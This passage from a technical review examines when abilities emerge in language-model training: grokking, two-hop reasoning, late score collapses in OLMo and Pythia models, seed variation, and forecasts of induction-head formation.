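The longest gap comes from Pythia-2.8B. Billa screened seven extra benchmarks for one that the model learned late, and chose a logical-deduction task about putting things in order. RankMe reached its low point at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was zero up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent at the end of training, step 143,000. Billa gives the gap as about 49,000 steps, apparently from the recovery to the checkpoint with 24 per cent accuracy. The gap would be about 142,000 steps by the 50 per cent standard he used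 for the small models.

The 410-million-parameter model's activity on the same prompts also collapsed at step 32 and recovered, but its accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent. So the same signal preceded lasting improvement in one model and failure in the other.

Billa found no gap on seven easier benchmarks, as he had predicted, because he expected the models to learn easy tasks during the collapse itself. He may be right, but any missing gap can be explained by calling the task easy unless someone measures difficulty separately from how late the model learns the task. Control runs on shuffled answers, like those that exposed false alarms in modular addition, would be a better test. If RankMe also collapses and recovers in those runs, the pattern reflects the start of training rather than an ability about to appear.

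### Two-hop questions: half of the mechanism arrives first

Suppose a model has learned that Ana's teacher is Ben and that Ben lives in Lima. "Where does Ana's teacher live?" is a two-hop question, and Ben, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), He, Zhang and colleagues trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts and on two-hop questions about most of them. They kept 2,000 facts out of the two-hop questions, so these appeared in training only as single facts, and then tested the models on two-hop questions that used them.

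Their transformers apply the same layers repeatedly. An ordinary transformer tends to find Ben in its early layers, and its later layers may not have learned to look up facts about him. With shared layers, the same weights can do both lookups.

He and colleagues looked for the bridge entity using the logit lens, which decodes a model's intermediate activity as if it were the final output. Training accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 steps. By about 300,000, the bridge entity appeared consistently on the test questions. The final answers did not settle at high accuracy until after a million steps. So for several hundred thousand steps, the model could identify Ben but often failed to answer Lima.

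In a second version, He and colleagues added training questions that combined each reserved fact with an ordinary one, in both the first and the second position, but still left out every combination of two reserved facts. The long delay disappeared, and within 300,000 steps every correct answer on the test questions came with the right bridge entity. They conclude that the model builds its two-hop circuit early, on the ordinary facts, and that the late rise in accuracy during grokking comes from slowly connecting the other memorised facts to this circuit, not from a new way of reasoning.

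A third version shows that the accuracy curve alone isn't enough to identify grokking. When the added questions used the reserved facts only in the second position, test accuracy still rose long after training accuracy, as it does in grokking, but the bridge entity didn't appear in the middle layers. He and colleagues call this "fake grokking".

The logit lens might have missed a bridge entity that the model encoded in some other form, and no one intervened on the circuit to check. A further test by He and colleagues makes that less likely. They taught the finished models 2,000 new facts. Models with the circuit could soon answer two-hop questions in which the new fact came first, whereas the fake-grokked models memorised the new facts but couldn't combine them with old ones. Even the models with the circuit failed when the new fact came second, so they had learned something narrower than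 a general rule for combining facts. These results are for transformers with shared layers, and ordinary transformers may behave differently.

### Telling an ability from its ingredients

An ability was present at a checkpoint if changing the prompt or the internal activity, without changing the weights or supplying the answer, produces right answers on held-out cases. The same change should fail on earlier checkpoints, because otherwise the change itself may be producing the right answers. The small blue circles meet this standard. Restricted loss comes close in modular addition, because it tests whether the circuit's contribution alone could give the right answers. A readable answer, a recovered RankMe or a bridge entity without a final answer is evidence only that part of what the ability needs is present.

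Fast learning is harder to classify. One of Lam-Muir's models took 13,055 epochs to learn three-step questions in sentence form and then only 8 to learn four-step ones. That speed doesn't show that it could already do four steps, because it never got more than 3 of 40 four-step questions right during the first stage, and it was trained on four-step questions during the 8 epochs. Lam-Muir leaves open whether the model already had the ability without expressing it or quickly put it together from parts.

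Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied this kind of readiness in OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model with public checkpoints. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers to a problem and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Before this training, two checkpoints each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of arithmetic problems. After it, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other reached 55 per cent. The ordinary score did not show this large difference between the checkpoints, but because the training rewarded correct answers, it could have taught the second checkpoint the skill.

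To rule that out, Mao and colleagues also gave rewards at random, which they prove carry no information about which answers are right. Early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 percentage points on average and random ones by 4.3. Shortly into mid-training, a later stage with more curated and task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points on average, from 13.5 per cent. Most of that gain came from four of the eight runs, which ended between 59 and 77.5 per cent. The effect was also unstable across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8.

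In one experiment, Mao and colleagues also replaced the arithmetic question in each training prompt with random tokens, but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 per cent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never went above 23 per cent.

Picking the best run requires knowing the right answers, so the best result is weak evidence of how reliably the method works. But choosing one run out of 32 supplies at most 5 bits of information, far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so most of what that run used must already have been in the model.

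Mao and colleagues caution that training may have done something shallow, such as teaching the model a way of writing out answers that makes correct ones more likely. A shallow change would tell us more about when the birth window occurred, because it would mean that the model could already do the arithmetic before training with random rewards began and that the usual test had failed to show it.

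## Scores that jump and then collapse

A test can miss an ability that a model already has. It can also detect an ability that the model later loses or stops using, in which case the birth window dates the rise correctly but doesn't show whether the finished model still has the ability.

### Early peaks in a small story model

In *What a Small Autoregressive Transformer Briefly Learns and Then Forgets*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on simple stories, using five seeds. Most of the word associations they tested emerged at reproducible times, and the model appeared to keep them. But on three of the eight tests of sentence structure, the score peaked between steps 180 and 2,130 and then fell in every run.

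| Test | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a sentence | 74% | 24% |
| Continuing after a modal verb, such as "can" | 87% | 66% |
| Ordering adjectives | 89% | 64% |

A score can fall like this without the model losing any grammar. Suppose a test accepts only a full stop after "The dog ran". Early in training, a model might predict a full stop there just because full stops are common. A better model would also give some probability to "away" and "to", so the score could fall as the predictions improved. Measuring how well each checkpoint predicts the real sentence endings in unseen stories would help to distinguish this from a loss of grammar.

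Li and Sreedhar compared the peak and final checkpoints of two further training runs to find where in the network the collapse in the sentence-ending score originated. They used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal activity with activity from another run of the model, here apparently from the other checkpoint. If patching a layer restores the score, a change in or before that layer probably caused the fall. Patching the first three layers raised the score by 38.3 percentage points with one seed (z = 2.85) and 23.3 with the other (z = 1.83). The second result falls short of the usual cut-off of 1.96.

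They also removed attention heads one at a time and found one critical head in each of the two seeds, both in the first layer but not the same head. Removing a head whose effect had reversed since the peak helped on some tests and hurt on others. The head had probably acquired another function, because removing a head that had simply deteriorated should not have opposite effects. Li and Sreedhar present this as a hypothesis from one small model and say they have located the collapse but not fully explained it.

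*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) also studies an 11.5-million-parameter model and suggests that a rule's survival depends on the text around it. Filtering the training text could remove a rare rule from the model without deleting any examples of it, and further training on a different mix of text could undo rules the model had already learned. Neither effect showed in the loss curve. The researchers tested their causal claim by editing how often gendered pronouns appeared in a small synthetic corpus, so it is unclear how far the result extends to larger models.

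### From a general solution to a memorised one

Some transformers reverse the order seen in grokking, where a network memorises first and generalises later. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* describes models trained on artificial data that they could predict either from the examples in the prompt or from information stored in their weights. The models first learned to use the prompt, but lost that ability as they came to rely on their weights, while the training loss fell throughout.

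*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studies a similar change in transformers that estimate a linear relation from examples in the prompt. The transformers first approach ridge regression, a standard method that works for relations they have never seen, and then move towards a solution specialised to the relations in their training data.

If the memorised solution has a lower loss, that would explain why training ends there, but it is harder to explain why the general solution appears first and then fades. The paper treats the change as a form of Bayesian inference, which can favour a simpler solution at first and a more complex one once there is enough data to justify the complexity. On this account, the general ability fades because the model keeps getting better at its training task, so we wouldn't expect more training on the same data to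 bring it back.

### Swings after trillions of tokens

The peaks in the story model came early in training, but scores can also collapse very late. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested public checkpoints from the OLMo3 and Apertus language model families on questions where a simple pattern leads to the wrong answer.

In Wen and colleagues' "answer+1" test, the prompt contains solved sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The next question breaks the sequence. After 32 solved sums, for instance, the next question is 68 − 62. The right answer is 6, but a model that continues the pattern will assign 33 a higher probability. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answers on 494 questions and averaged the results over four random selections of solved sums.

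The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 model scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. These swings are too large to be due to the limited number of questions, which gives a standard error of only about 2 percentage points.

The model could probably still subtract. If it had forgotten how and was guessing between the two answers, it would have scored about 50 per cent, so a score of zero means it consistently preferred the pattern. Its accuracy on ten ordinary benchmarks, including maths word problems, also stayed stable throughout pre-training. The test therefore measures which of two strategies the model uses when they conflict, and a sharp rise in the score marks a change of strategy more than the emergence of arithmetic ability.

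The swings also appeared when Wen and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, so rounding alone doesn't explain them. But probabilities can also exaggerate a change. If the two answers have all the probability between them, moving the log-odds from +1 to −1 moves this score from +0.46 to −0.46. The log-odds would better show the size of the internal change.

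Other tests produced similar swings. In one, the model read 90 facts about Hitler that did not name him and then answered questions about him. From 2 trillion tokens onwards, it identified him about 90 per cent of the time, but its accuracy on questions that required further knowledge, such as the name of his doctor, moved between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints. But the test had only five questions per historical figure, so a change on one question could move the score by 20 points or more.

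### Why averaging checkpoints doesn't remove the swings

The scores may swing because the weights jitter around a stable solution. If so, averaging the weights of several checkpoints should cancel most of the jitter and steady the score. Wen and colleagues averaged five consecutive checkpoints along the oscillating curves, which reduced the swings but did not remove them. They also trained a checkpoint for one more step on random text, and the answer probabilities barely changed, even with a large learning rate.

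These results are evidence against rapid jitter, but they don't rule out slower drift. Small changes in the same direction can add up over the many updates between checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart. If the drift lasts longer than the span of the five checkpoints, their average will drift too.

Wen and colleagues instead propose that general circuits compete with shallow ones learned earlier for a model's limited capacity. Recent training text may then shift the model from one kind to the other. If neighbouring checkpoints rely on different circuits, averaging their weights mixes the circuits, and the result depends on which ones dominate. This would explain why averaging helps only partly.

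The effect of model size is consistent with this account. The 7-billion-parameter model followed the misleading pattern more persistently and scored near zero on one letter-counting test throughout pre-training. The 32-billion-parameter model gave the right answers more often but could suddenly stop doing so.

A small experiment gives more direct evidence for the role of the training text. Wen and colleagues continued training one checkpoint on three selections of the original text. The answer+1 score kept swinging with a random selection. The model settled on following the pattern when trained on text that had favoured the pattern in the original run, and on doing the sums when trained on text that had favoured generalisation.

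This shows that the choice of text can control the swings, but not that limited capacity causes them. The original text was also randomly shuffled, so different stretches of 20 billion tokens should have had a very similar mix. Chance differences between them could decide the outcome only if the two strategies were very closely balanced. Wen and colleagues wrote in a May 2026 blog version that the data "decides" which circuits win, but in the abstract of the September paper they wrote "may decide".

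The swings don't look like a single switch between two modes of the whole model either, because a checkpoint that generalises well on one test can do badly on another. In another test, the prompt reversed the labels of positive and negative film reviews, and the model had to follow the reversed labels. Across checkpoints, the correlation between scores on two sets of reviews was only 0.43, and the correlation between scores on reviews and on a similar test about the topics of questions was close to zero.

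Choosing a checkpoint by these tests can still make a practical difference. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well across their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion, and gave both the same further training on maths. The earlier checkpoint then scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8 per cent. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pre-training checkpoint. The comparison covers only a few checkpoints, but it is a reason not to assume that the latest one generalises best.

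Internal measures did not reliably track the swings. When Wen and colleagues chose the best layer for each measure, RankMe and four others had average correlations with generalisation of roughly 0.35 to 0.56 across 14 datasets. A random measure reached about 0.4 when its layer was chosen the same way.

### A dip below chance

A score can also fall before the lasting rise begins. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should continue with Mary, the name that appears once, rather than John, which appears twice. They scored only which of the two names the model preferred, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

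The 160-million-parameter model started near 50 per cent, fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000 and later rose to nearly 100 per cent. Meanwhile, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine more runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights all dipped below 50 per cent, to an average of 27.7 per cent.

The dip concerns only the choice between the two names. At its lowest point, the model gave John a probability of about 2.4 per cent and Mary about 1.2 per cent, and on nearly 99 per cent of prompts it gave some other word the highest probability.

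Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two mechanisms that develop at different times. Early in training, some attention heads copy the repeated name towards the output. A head that lowers that name's score becomes active only later. In the 160-million-parameter model, this head gave the second "John" 0.9 per cent of its attention at step 2,000 and 85 per cent at step 3,000.

They tested the first half of this account by replacing the copying heads' outputs with the heads' average outputs on prompts without a repeated name. The preference for the right name improved in all four models they tested. When they changed the name that the heads read at its first mention, the heads' output shifted towards the new name, which is good evidence that the heads were copying the name they read.

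For the other half, they used a transplant. They took the suppressing head's weights from the end of training and put them into the same head at the model's lowest point, leaving every other weight unchanged. They measured the effect with the logit difference (LD), the raw score of the right name minus that of the repeated one:

share of gap closed = (LD after transplant − LD at lowest point) / (LD at end of training − LD at lowest point)

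For the 160-million-parameter model, this is (0.849 + 0.753) / (3.790 + 0.753), or 35.3 per cent. As a control, they transplanted eight randomly chosen heads together.

| Parameters | Accuracy at lowest point | Accuracy after transplant | Gap closed | Gap closed by eight random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 31.7% | 68.7% | 35.3% | −4.7% |
| 410 million | 29.3% | 89.3% | 67.9% | 10.7% |
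| 1 billion | 36.3% | 81.0% | 40.5% | 5.9% |

One late-developing head was therefore enough to move each model well above chance. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 raised accuracy in the smallest model only to 36.3 per cent, so the early head was not simply doing the right computation too weakly. But the late-developing head doesn't fully explain the recovery, because the finished models still chose the right name on 78, 90 and 99 per cent of prompts when Dahiya and Blondin disabled it.

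Copying may develop first because it is useful much more often in ordinary text, but this is still an open question. Dahiya and Blondin tested the effect of task frequency by mixing name sentences into the training text of a small model. When name sentences made up 5 or 15 per cent of the sequences, accuracy on unseen names dipped to about 46 per cent and then rose to about 90 per cent. With 300 test prompts, a dip of that size could be noise in a single run, but it appeared with all three seeds.

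At 30 per cent, there was no dip, but the model finished with only 75.7 per cent accuracy on unseen names, despite answering every prompt with trained names correctly. A dip is therefore not a reliable sign that the model will generalise poorly.

### What to report beside the birth window

A birth window should come with the peak score, the final score and a measure of persistence. One simple measure is:

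persistence = training steps with the score at or above τ after first passage / all training steps after first passage

Here τ is the threshold used to date the rise. The peak and final scores reveal the collapse on sentence endings, from 74 to 24 per cent. If the run had ended at 2.21 trillion tokens, they would miss the collapse on the answer+1 test, because both scores would be close to 81 per cent. Persistence would show that collapse only if a checkpoint fell inside it, which would not be the case with checkpoints only at 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens.

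The lowest score after first passage is also worth reporting. In Dahiya and Blondin's test of factual recall, accuracy was 56.7 per cent at step 512, 8.3 per cent at step 3,000 and 91.7 per cent at the end of training. With a threshold of 55 per cent, first passage would come no later than step 512, long before the lasting rise.

The highest and lowest of many noisy scores are biased, because each is extreme partly by luck. Dahiya and Blondin avoided this bias by choosing the lowest-scoring checkpoint with one set of names and measuring its accuracy with another. Researchers can do the same for a peak.

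A binary search over checkpoints tests one in the middle and discards half of the run, so it works only if the score stays above the threshold after first crossing it. If the search tested OLMo3 at 2.19 trillion tokens, it would find a score below the threshold and discard everything earlier, including the checkpoint that had scored 81 per cent.

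## Repeated runs: how much timing varies and whether it can be forecast

Even a correctly dated birth window may be little help in predicting when the ability will emerge in the next run. Two models that differ only in their seed can acquire an ability thousands of steps apart, or one may never acquire it. Some researchers conclude that the timing is random, while others claim to have forecast it.

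### Ten runs of each model

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compares Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that started from different random weights. The researchers tested four abilities with one prompt each: copying a string of numbers, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about Mary and John.

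A run counts as having an ability if its most likely next token is right at the final checkpoint, step 143,000. To find when the ability appeared, the researchers used a binary search, which tests at most eight of the 154 public checkpoints. They recorded the date as the midpoint between the first checkpoint with the right answer and the one before it. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so most dates are uncertain by 500 steps either way. The search assumes that a model keeps getting the answer right once it has done so, and the researchers report that this held in their runs.

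All ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters learned to copy the string, but only some runs at smaller sizes did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing still varied widely between runs of the same size.

The Mary and John prompt was harder, and most runs at around 124 million parameters failed it, partly because passing required Mary to be more likely than every other token. Dahiya and Blondin had compared only the two names.

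The results also depend on the prompt, because each ability was tested with only one. When the researchers tried several number strings on the 410-million-parameter models, they kept only the runs that could copy all of them and listed seven. Three of the ten runs counted as having learned to copy therefore seem to have failed on another string. Within a run, copying also emerged at different times for different strings, so some of the variation between seeds may be due to the choice of string.

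The jump also appears in the probability the model assigns to the right number, so it does not come from counting only the model's first choice. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an explainer about the same experiments, describes a 410-million-parameter run in which this probability stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 within a short interval. Plotting log-probability would be a stricter test, because a thousandfold rise from 0.00001 to 0.01 looks flat on a linear scale.

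### Moving attention patterns back in time

To find out what had changed, the researchers compared the checkpoints on either side of each jump. A head's output is its attention weights multiplied by the information at each position:

output = S × V

They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded each head's attention weights, S′. Then they ran it through the earlier checkpoint with one head computing S′ × V, so that only that head's attention weights came from the later checkpoint. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the right token. Patching the top 16 together recovered most of the jump. For the copying task, the top heads included a previous-token head and a copying head, the same two roles as in induction.

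This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed apart from the attention patterns. But the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, and an attention pattern for one prompt can point directly to the answer. Choosing heads using some prompts and patching them on others would be a fairer test. They did check whether different strings relied on the same heads. In the seven runs, the sets of 16 heads shared 7 to 46 per cent of their members, compared with 3 to 7 per cent expected by chance.

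### Why finding a pattern can take a random amount of time

Nobody knows the ideal attention pattern for ordinary text, so the researchers also built a task where it is known. The model reads 16 random bits and produces 16 more. Each output bit depends on three of the input bits and is 1 if an odd number of them are 1s.

A head that attends to only two of the right three bits doesn't lower the loss, because without the third bit the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The model therefore has to search among the 560 ways of choosing three bits from 16, and how long that takes is largely luck. Models trained with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times, and the loss on each bit dropped suddenly.

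The task was hardest when each answer depended on about half of the input bits, which is also when there are the most possible sets of bits. With eight of 16 bits, there are 12,870 possible sets, and the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right bits, it learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head has a separate chance of learning the pattern. If that chance were 1 per cent in a given stretch of training, the chance that at least one head learns it would be about 8 per cent with eight heads and about 28 per cent with 32. This could explain why larger Pythia models learn earlier and more reliably. But adding layers made this task harder, and larger Pythia models usually have more layers as well as more heads.

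A partly formed circuit is probably more useful on ordinary text, because attending to nearly the right place can already improve a prediction. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) estimates that each extra part of a circuit multiplies the waiting time by at least 11 in an artificial task of this kind, but by only about 1.26 in Pythia. The Pythia figure is rough because it relies on dates from widely spaced checkpoints.

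The randomness of the timing also seems to depend on task difficulty. Dong trained small transformers on artificial tasks, with 60 seeds per setting. On the easiest tasks, the waiting time varied by only about 7 per cent around its mean. On the hardest, it was close to memoryless after a minimum delay: a model's chance of learning the task in the next 100 steps hardly depended on how long it had already trained. Emergence on these hardest tasks was therefore close to a coin flip at each step, although the explainer says it isn't one.

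Models may vary less in the order in which they learn tasks than in when they learn each one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares the order in which different models reach a score of 0.5 on about 100 tasks. The rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.86. A correlation can be this high even if tasks of similar difficulty often swap places, so one model's order may not predict another's exactly. The comparison is also between different models, not between runs of one model with different seeds.

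### Forecasting from a precursor

A change inside the model might give some warning that an ability is about to emerge, even if nobody can predict the timing from the seed. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this for induction by training 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, varying only the seed.

The precursor is the previous-token head, which an induction head needs to work. Howe raised an alarm when a head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10. Induction counted as present once the model's copy advantage, a measure of how much better it predicts repeated text, was at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests. Two nats is roughly a sevenfold increase in the probability of the right token.

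Across the runs, induction emerged between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps earlier, with a median of 975, and the rank correlation between alarm step and emergence step was 0.977. A high correlation alone does not make a forecast useful. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, so it was detecting the jump as it happened.

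Howe turned the alarm into a forecast using split-conformal calibration, which sets the width of the interval from the forecast errors in one group of runs and tests it on another. Calibrating on 15 runs gave intervals 300 steps wide, which contained the true date in all of the other 15. An interval that ignored the alarm would have to be 1,750 steps wide to cover all 30 runs, so the precursor provides information about individual seeds.

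Howe had used the same experiment to develop the rule, so these runs were not a blind test. Howe then fixed the alarm threshold and the forecast, published them in a code repository, and trained new models with different settings. The forecast was that induction would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm.

| Test | What changed | Intervals containing the true date | False alarms in control runs |
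|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Only the seed | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Blind test | Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Blind test | New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The fixed gap of about 975 steps did not survive larger changes. Halving the learning rate or the batch size made the gap more than twice as long. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm usually came after about 84 per cent of the time to emergence. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a proportional rule:

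1.11 × alarm step ≤ emergence step ≤ 1.36 × alarm step

This proportional rule was right in all five runs of a further blind test at a new learning rate. It works across more settings but is much less precise, so it is much less useful for predicting how one seed will differ from another. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the forecast runs from about step 6,100 to step 7,500, which is nearly as wide as the whole spread among the original 30 seeds. In the five test runs, induction emerged at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, so a narrower range might work.

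### An alarm that fails when the precursor has another use

The control runs used models that could not learn induction, ten because their training data had no repeated passages and five because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm, but this was partly because a previous-token head was of little use in the original language unless passages repeated.

Howe therefore designed a language in which knowing the previous token helps even without repetition. The alarm then went off in all ten control runs. Howe had predicted this and prepared a stricter rule, which also required an early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. It gave no false alarms in the control runs. In ten runs that could learn induction, its alarm came a median of 1,900 steps before emergence and ranked the runs perfectly.

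As with the grokking alarms, the control runs revealed a fault that successful runs alone could not have shown. Howe reports no false alarms for suitably designed rules across 33 control runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9 per cent.

A more general approach would not require knowing the precursor. Howe cites *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, a 2026 preprint by Hennick and Corlouer, who look for examples whose losses start to fluctuate together, because a new ability is expected to affect many examples at once. At regular intervals, they record the loss on each of a fixed set of examples and compute the covariance matrix of these losses over a recent window. Their main warning signal is the variance of the matrix's eigenvalues, which rises when a few shared patterns account for most of the fluctuation.

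The preprint reports early signals in four settings, but Howe points out that it gives no lead times, false-alarm rate or calibrated forecasts. Howe's own general spectral signal for grokking seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but then failed a confirmation test. The signal raised false alarms and had mostly been detecting Howe's changes to the training set-up. Its failure doesn't refute the preprint, which used different signals.

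A forecast can also fail because of how the event is defined. Howe at first dated induction to the point when a score reached half its maximum in that run. In one public Pythia series, an outlier late in training made the maximum misleading. Suppose a score jumps from 0 to 10, stays there, and reaches 25 at one late checkpoint. Half the maximum is 12.5, which the jump never reaches, so the rule dates the ability to the outlier. Howe switched to fixed thresholds, which a late outlier can't change.

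### Why public checkpoints can't settle the question

To test whether a precursor forecasts differences between seeds, researchers need several runs with the same settings. One run per configuration can give a misleadingly good result. Suppose the precursor and the ability appear at steps 500 and 600 in a model trained with large batches, and at steps 5,000 and 6,000 in one trained with small batches. Batch size could explain the timing of both, so the precursor could seem to predict the ability very well across the two models without showing whether the ability also appears early in seeds where the precursor is unusually early.

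Howe says public model families have this problem because they offer one run per configuration. That is true of the five Pythia series Howe tested, but Pythia also has the ten seeds per size used in the sparse-attention study. For induction, the remaining obstacle is the spacing of the checkpoints. In all five series, induction was absent at step 512 and strong at step 1,000, with no public checkpoint in between. Among Howe's 30 runs, the slowest took 1.31 times as long as the fastest. A spread that size would fit easily in the gap between those checkpoints, so every seed would appear to learn induction at the same time.

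Public checkpoints can still show the order of events. An OLMo 2 model had a previous-token score of 0.22 after a billion training tokens, well above Howe's threshold, but did not yet copy repeated text. In the first OLMo model, induction passed the threshold between 8 and 12 billion tokens, later than Aoyama and colleagues had assumed.

### A forecast for other models, not other seeds

Dong reports from public checkpoints that induction appeared in five Pythia models at about 1.241 times the step at which the previous-token head did. Dong then fixed this ratio and tested it on six other models, of which five were versions trained on deduplicated text and one had a billion parameters. The median error was 5.0 per cent, and all six forecasts were within 25 per cent. A method that needs less computation, using only one attention score at step 512, was also within 25 per cent for all six, with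 a median error of 12.8 per cent.

Dong presents these results as a direct counterexample to the claim that timing depends randomly on a model's starting weights. But the six test models differ in configuration, not seed, so they can't show whether the method predicts differences between seeds.

The same gap between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 also makes the errors hard to interpret. Dong dates each head to when its attention score reaches 0.5, interpolating between checkpoints. By Howe's measurements, the previous-token score was 0.37 at step 512, and the induction score rose from 0.02 to 0.93 by step 1,000. If Dong's scores are similar, both heads crossed 0.5 inside this gap. If the previous-token score was 0.9 at step 1,000, interpolation would put the crossings at about steps 600 and 730, a ratio of 1.2, whatever happened between the checkpoints. The ratio also couldn't be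 used to forecast induction, which would already have appeared by the checkpoint needed to date the previous-token head.

The less demanding method does give a warning, since induction is still absent at step 512. But if induction always appears in this gap, a fixed guess of step 716 would be within 25 per cent of any date between steps 573 and 955. Six successes out of six are therefore weak evidence unless the method also beats a fixed guess. Dong compares the precursor with 200 random heads, which had an error of 42.5 per cent, but a fixed guess of 716 would be at most 40 per cent wrong anywhere in the gap.

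Dong's explanation for the ratio is also hard to reconcile with the ratio's accuracy. The explanation treats the formation of a circuit as a rare event with a memoryless waiting time. If that were true of induction in these models, individual runs should scatter widely around any forecast, and a median error of 5 per cent would be surprising. Induction in Pythia may be more like Dong's easy tasks, where the timing hardly varied.

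### Do the two sides disagree?

The forecasting studies and the sparse-attention study mostly tested different abilities. Both forecasting studies are about induction, but only one of the other study's four prompts, completing a repeated word, tests it directly. Even the smaller models learned that task fairly early. Copying a long string uses similar heads but is harder, and no one has forecast when a model will learn to continue a numbered list or choose between Mary and John.

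Induction may also be unusually easy to forecast, because researchers know its precursor and its timing varies little between seeds. In one of Dong's experiments, small Pythia models switched from ordinary text to a mixture rich in repetition, and induction then appeared after 506 ± 44 steps across five seeds. The forecasts therefore haven't been tested on the abilities whose timing varies most.

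The ten-seed study shows that starting weights can affect whether and when an ability appears. It can't show that the timing is unpredictable, because it didn't test predictions based on earlier internal changes. Howe's experiment shows that such predictions can work for individual seeds in small models, but only after most of the training steps before the ability appears have passed. These results are compatible, because timing that nobody can predict at step 0 may become predictable once part of the mechanism has formed.

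The existing Pythia runs could provide a better test. Researchers could choose an ability that emerges after step 1,000 and whose timing varies by many thousands of steps between seeds, such as copying a number string. They could then look for a precursor in five of the ten seeds, fix a forecasting rule, and test it on the other five. This would work only if the necessary attention patterns form at different times, because if they all appear between the same two public checkpoints, there is no earlier checkpoint in which to detect a precursor.

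### Rare tasks that small models don't retain

A model may also fail to acquire an ability because it keeps forgetting what it learns. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied this with a mixture of 32 simple prediction tasks, some much rarer than others. Each task has several features, and the model's width limits how many features it can represent. They proved that the best model of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility:

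utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature matters for it

Suppose a common task makes up 95 per cent of the data and its features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and 1/25. Their utilities are 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. A rare task makes up the other 5 per cent and needs one feature with importance 1, so that feature's utility is 0.05. A model with room for four features uses all four for the common task. A model with room for five also learns the rare task. The smaller model could have learned the rare task if trained on it alone, but in this mixture the common task takes up its capacity.

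Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then presented many examples of it together, keeping the total number of examples the same. Small models learned something from each group but lost it before the next one. Larger models kept part of the improvement and built on it.

They then added two artificial tasks to the pre-training text of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. They held out half of the 10,000 examples for each task. Task frequency ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks, and their accuracy on held-out examples rose too.

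The evidence that small language models learn and then forget is less direct than the evidence from the simple prediction tasks. In OLMo, putting 100 examples in every hundredth batch led to a higher task loss than putting one example in every batch, although the total was the same. Larger models also retained more of the improvement between groups of examples. Both results are consistent with forgetting, but Huang and colleagues don't report small OLMo models reaching high held-out accuracy and then losing it.

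Huang and colleagues also measured whether ordinary text pushed the weights in the direction that would improve the comparison task. The cosine similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 for the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero (± 0.02) for the billion-parameter one. They interpret the larger value as interference. But a positive average should help the task, so any harm probably comes from the large swings between batches.

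Competition for capacity explains why larger models learn rarer tasks, but it doesn't easily explain why one small Pythia model learns to copy a string and another of the same size never does. Luck in finding the right attention pattern could explain that. Closely spaced checkpoints should help tell the two explanations apart, because a model that hasn't found the pattern should stay near chance, while one that keeps forgetting the task should improve briefly after each group of relevant examples.

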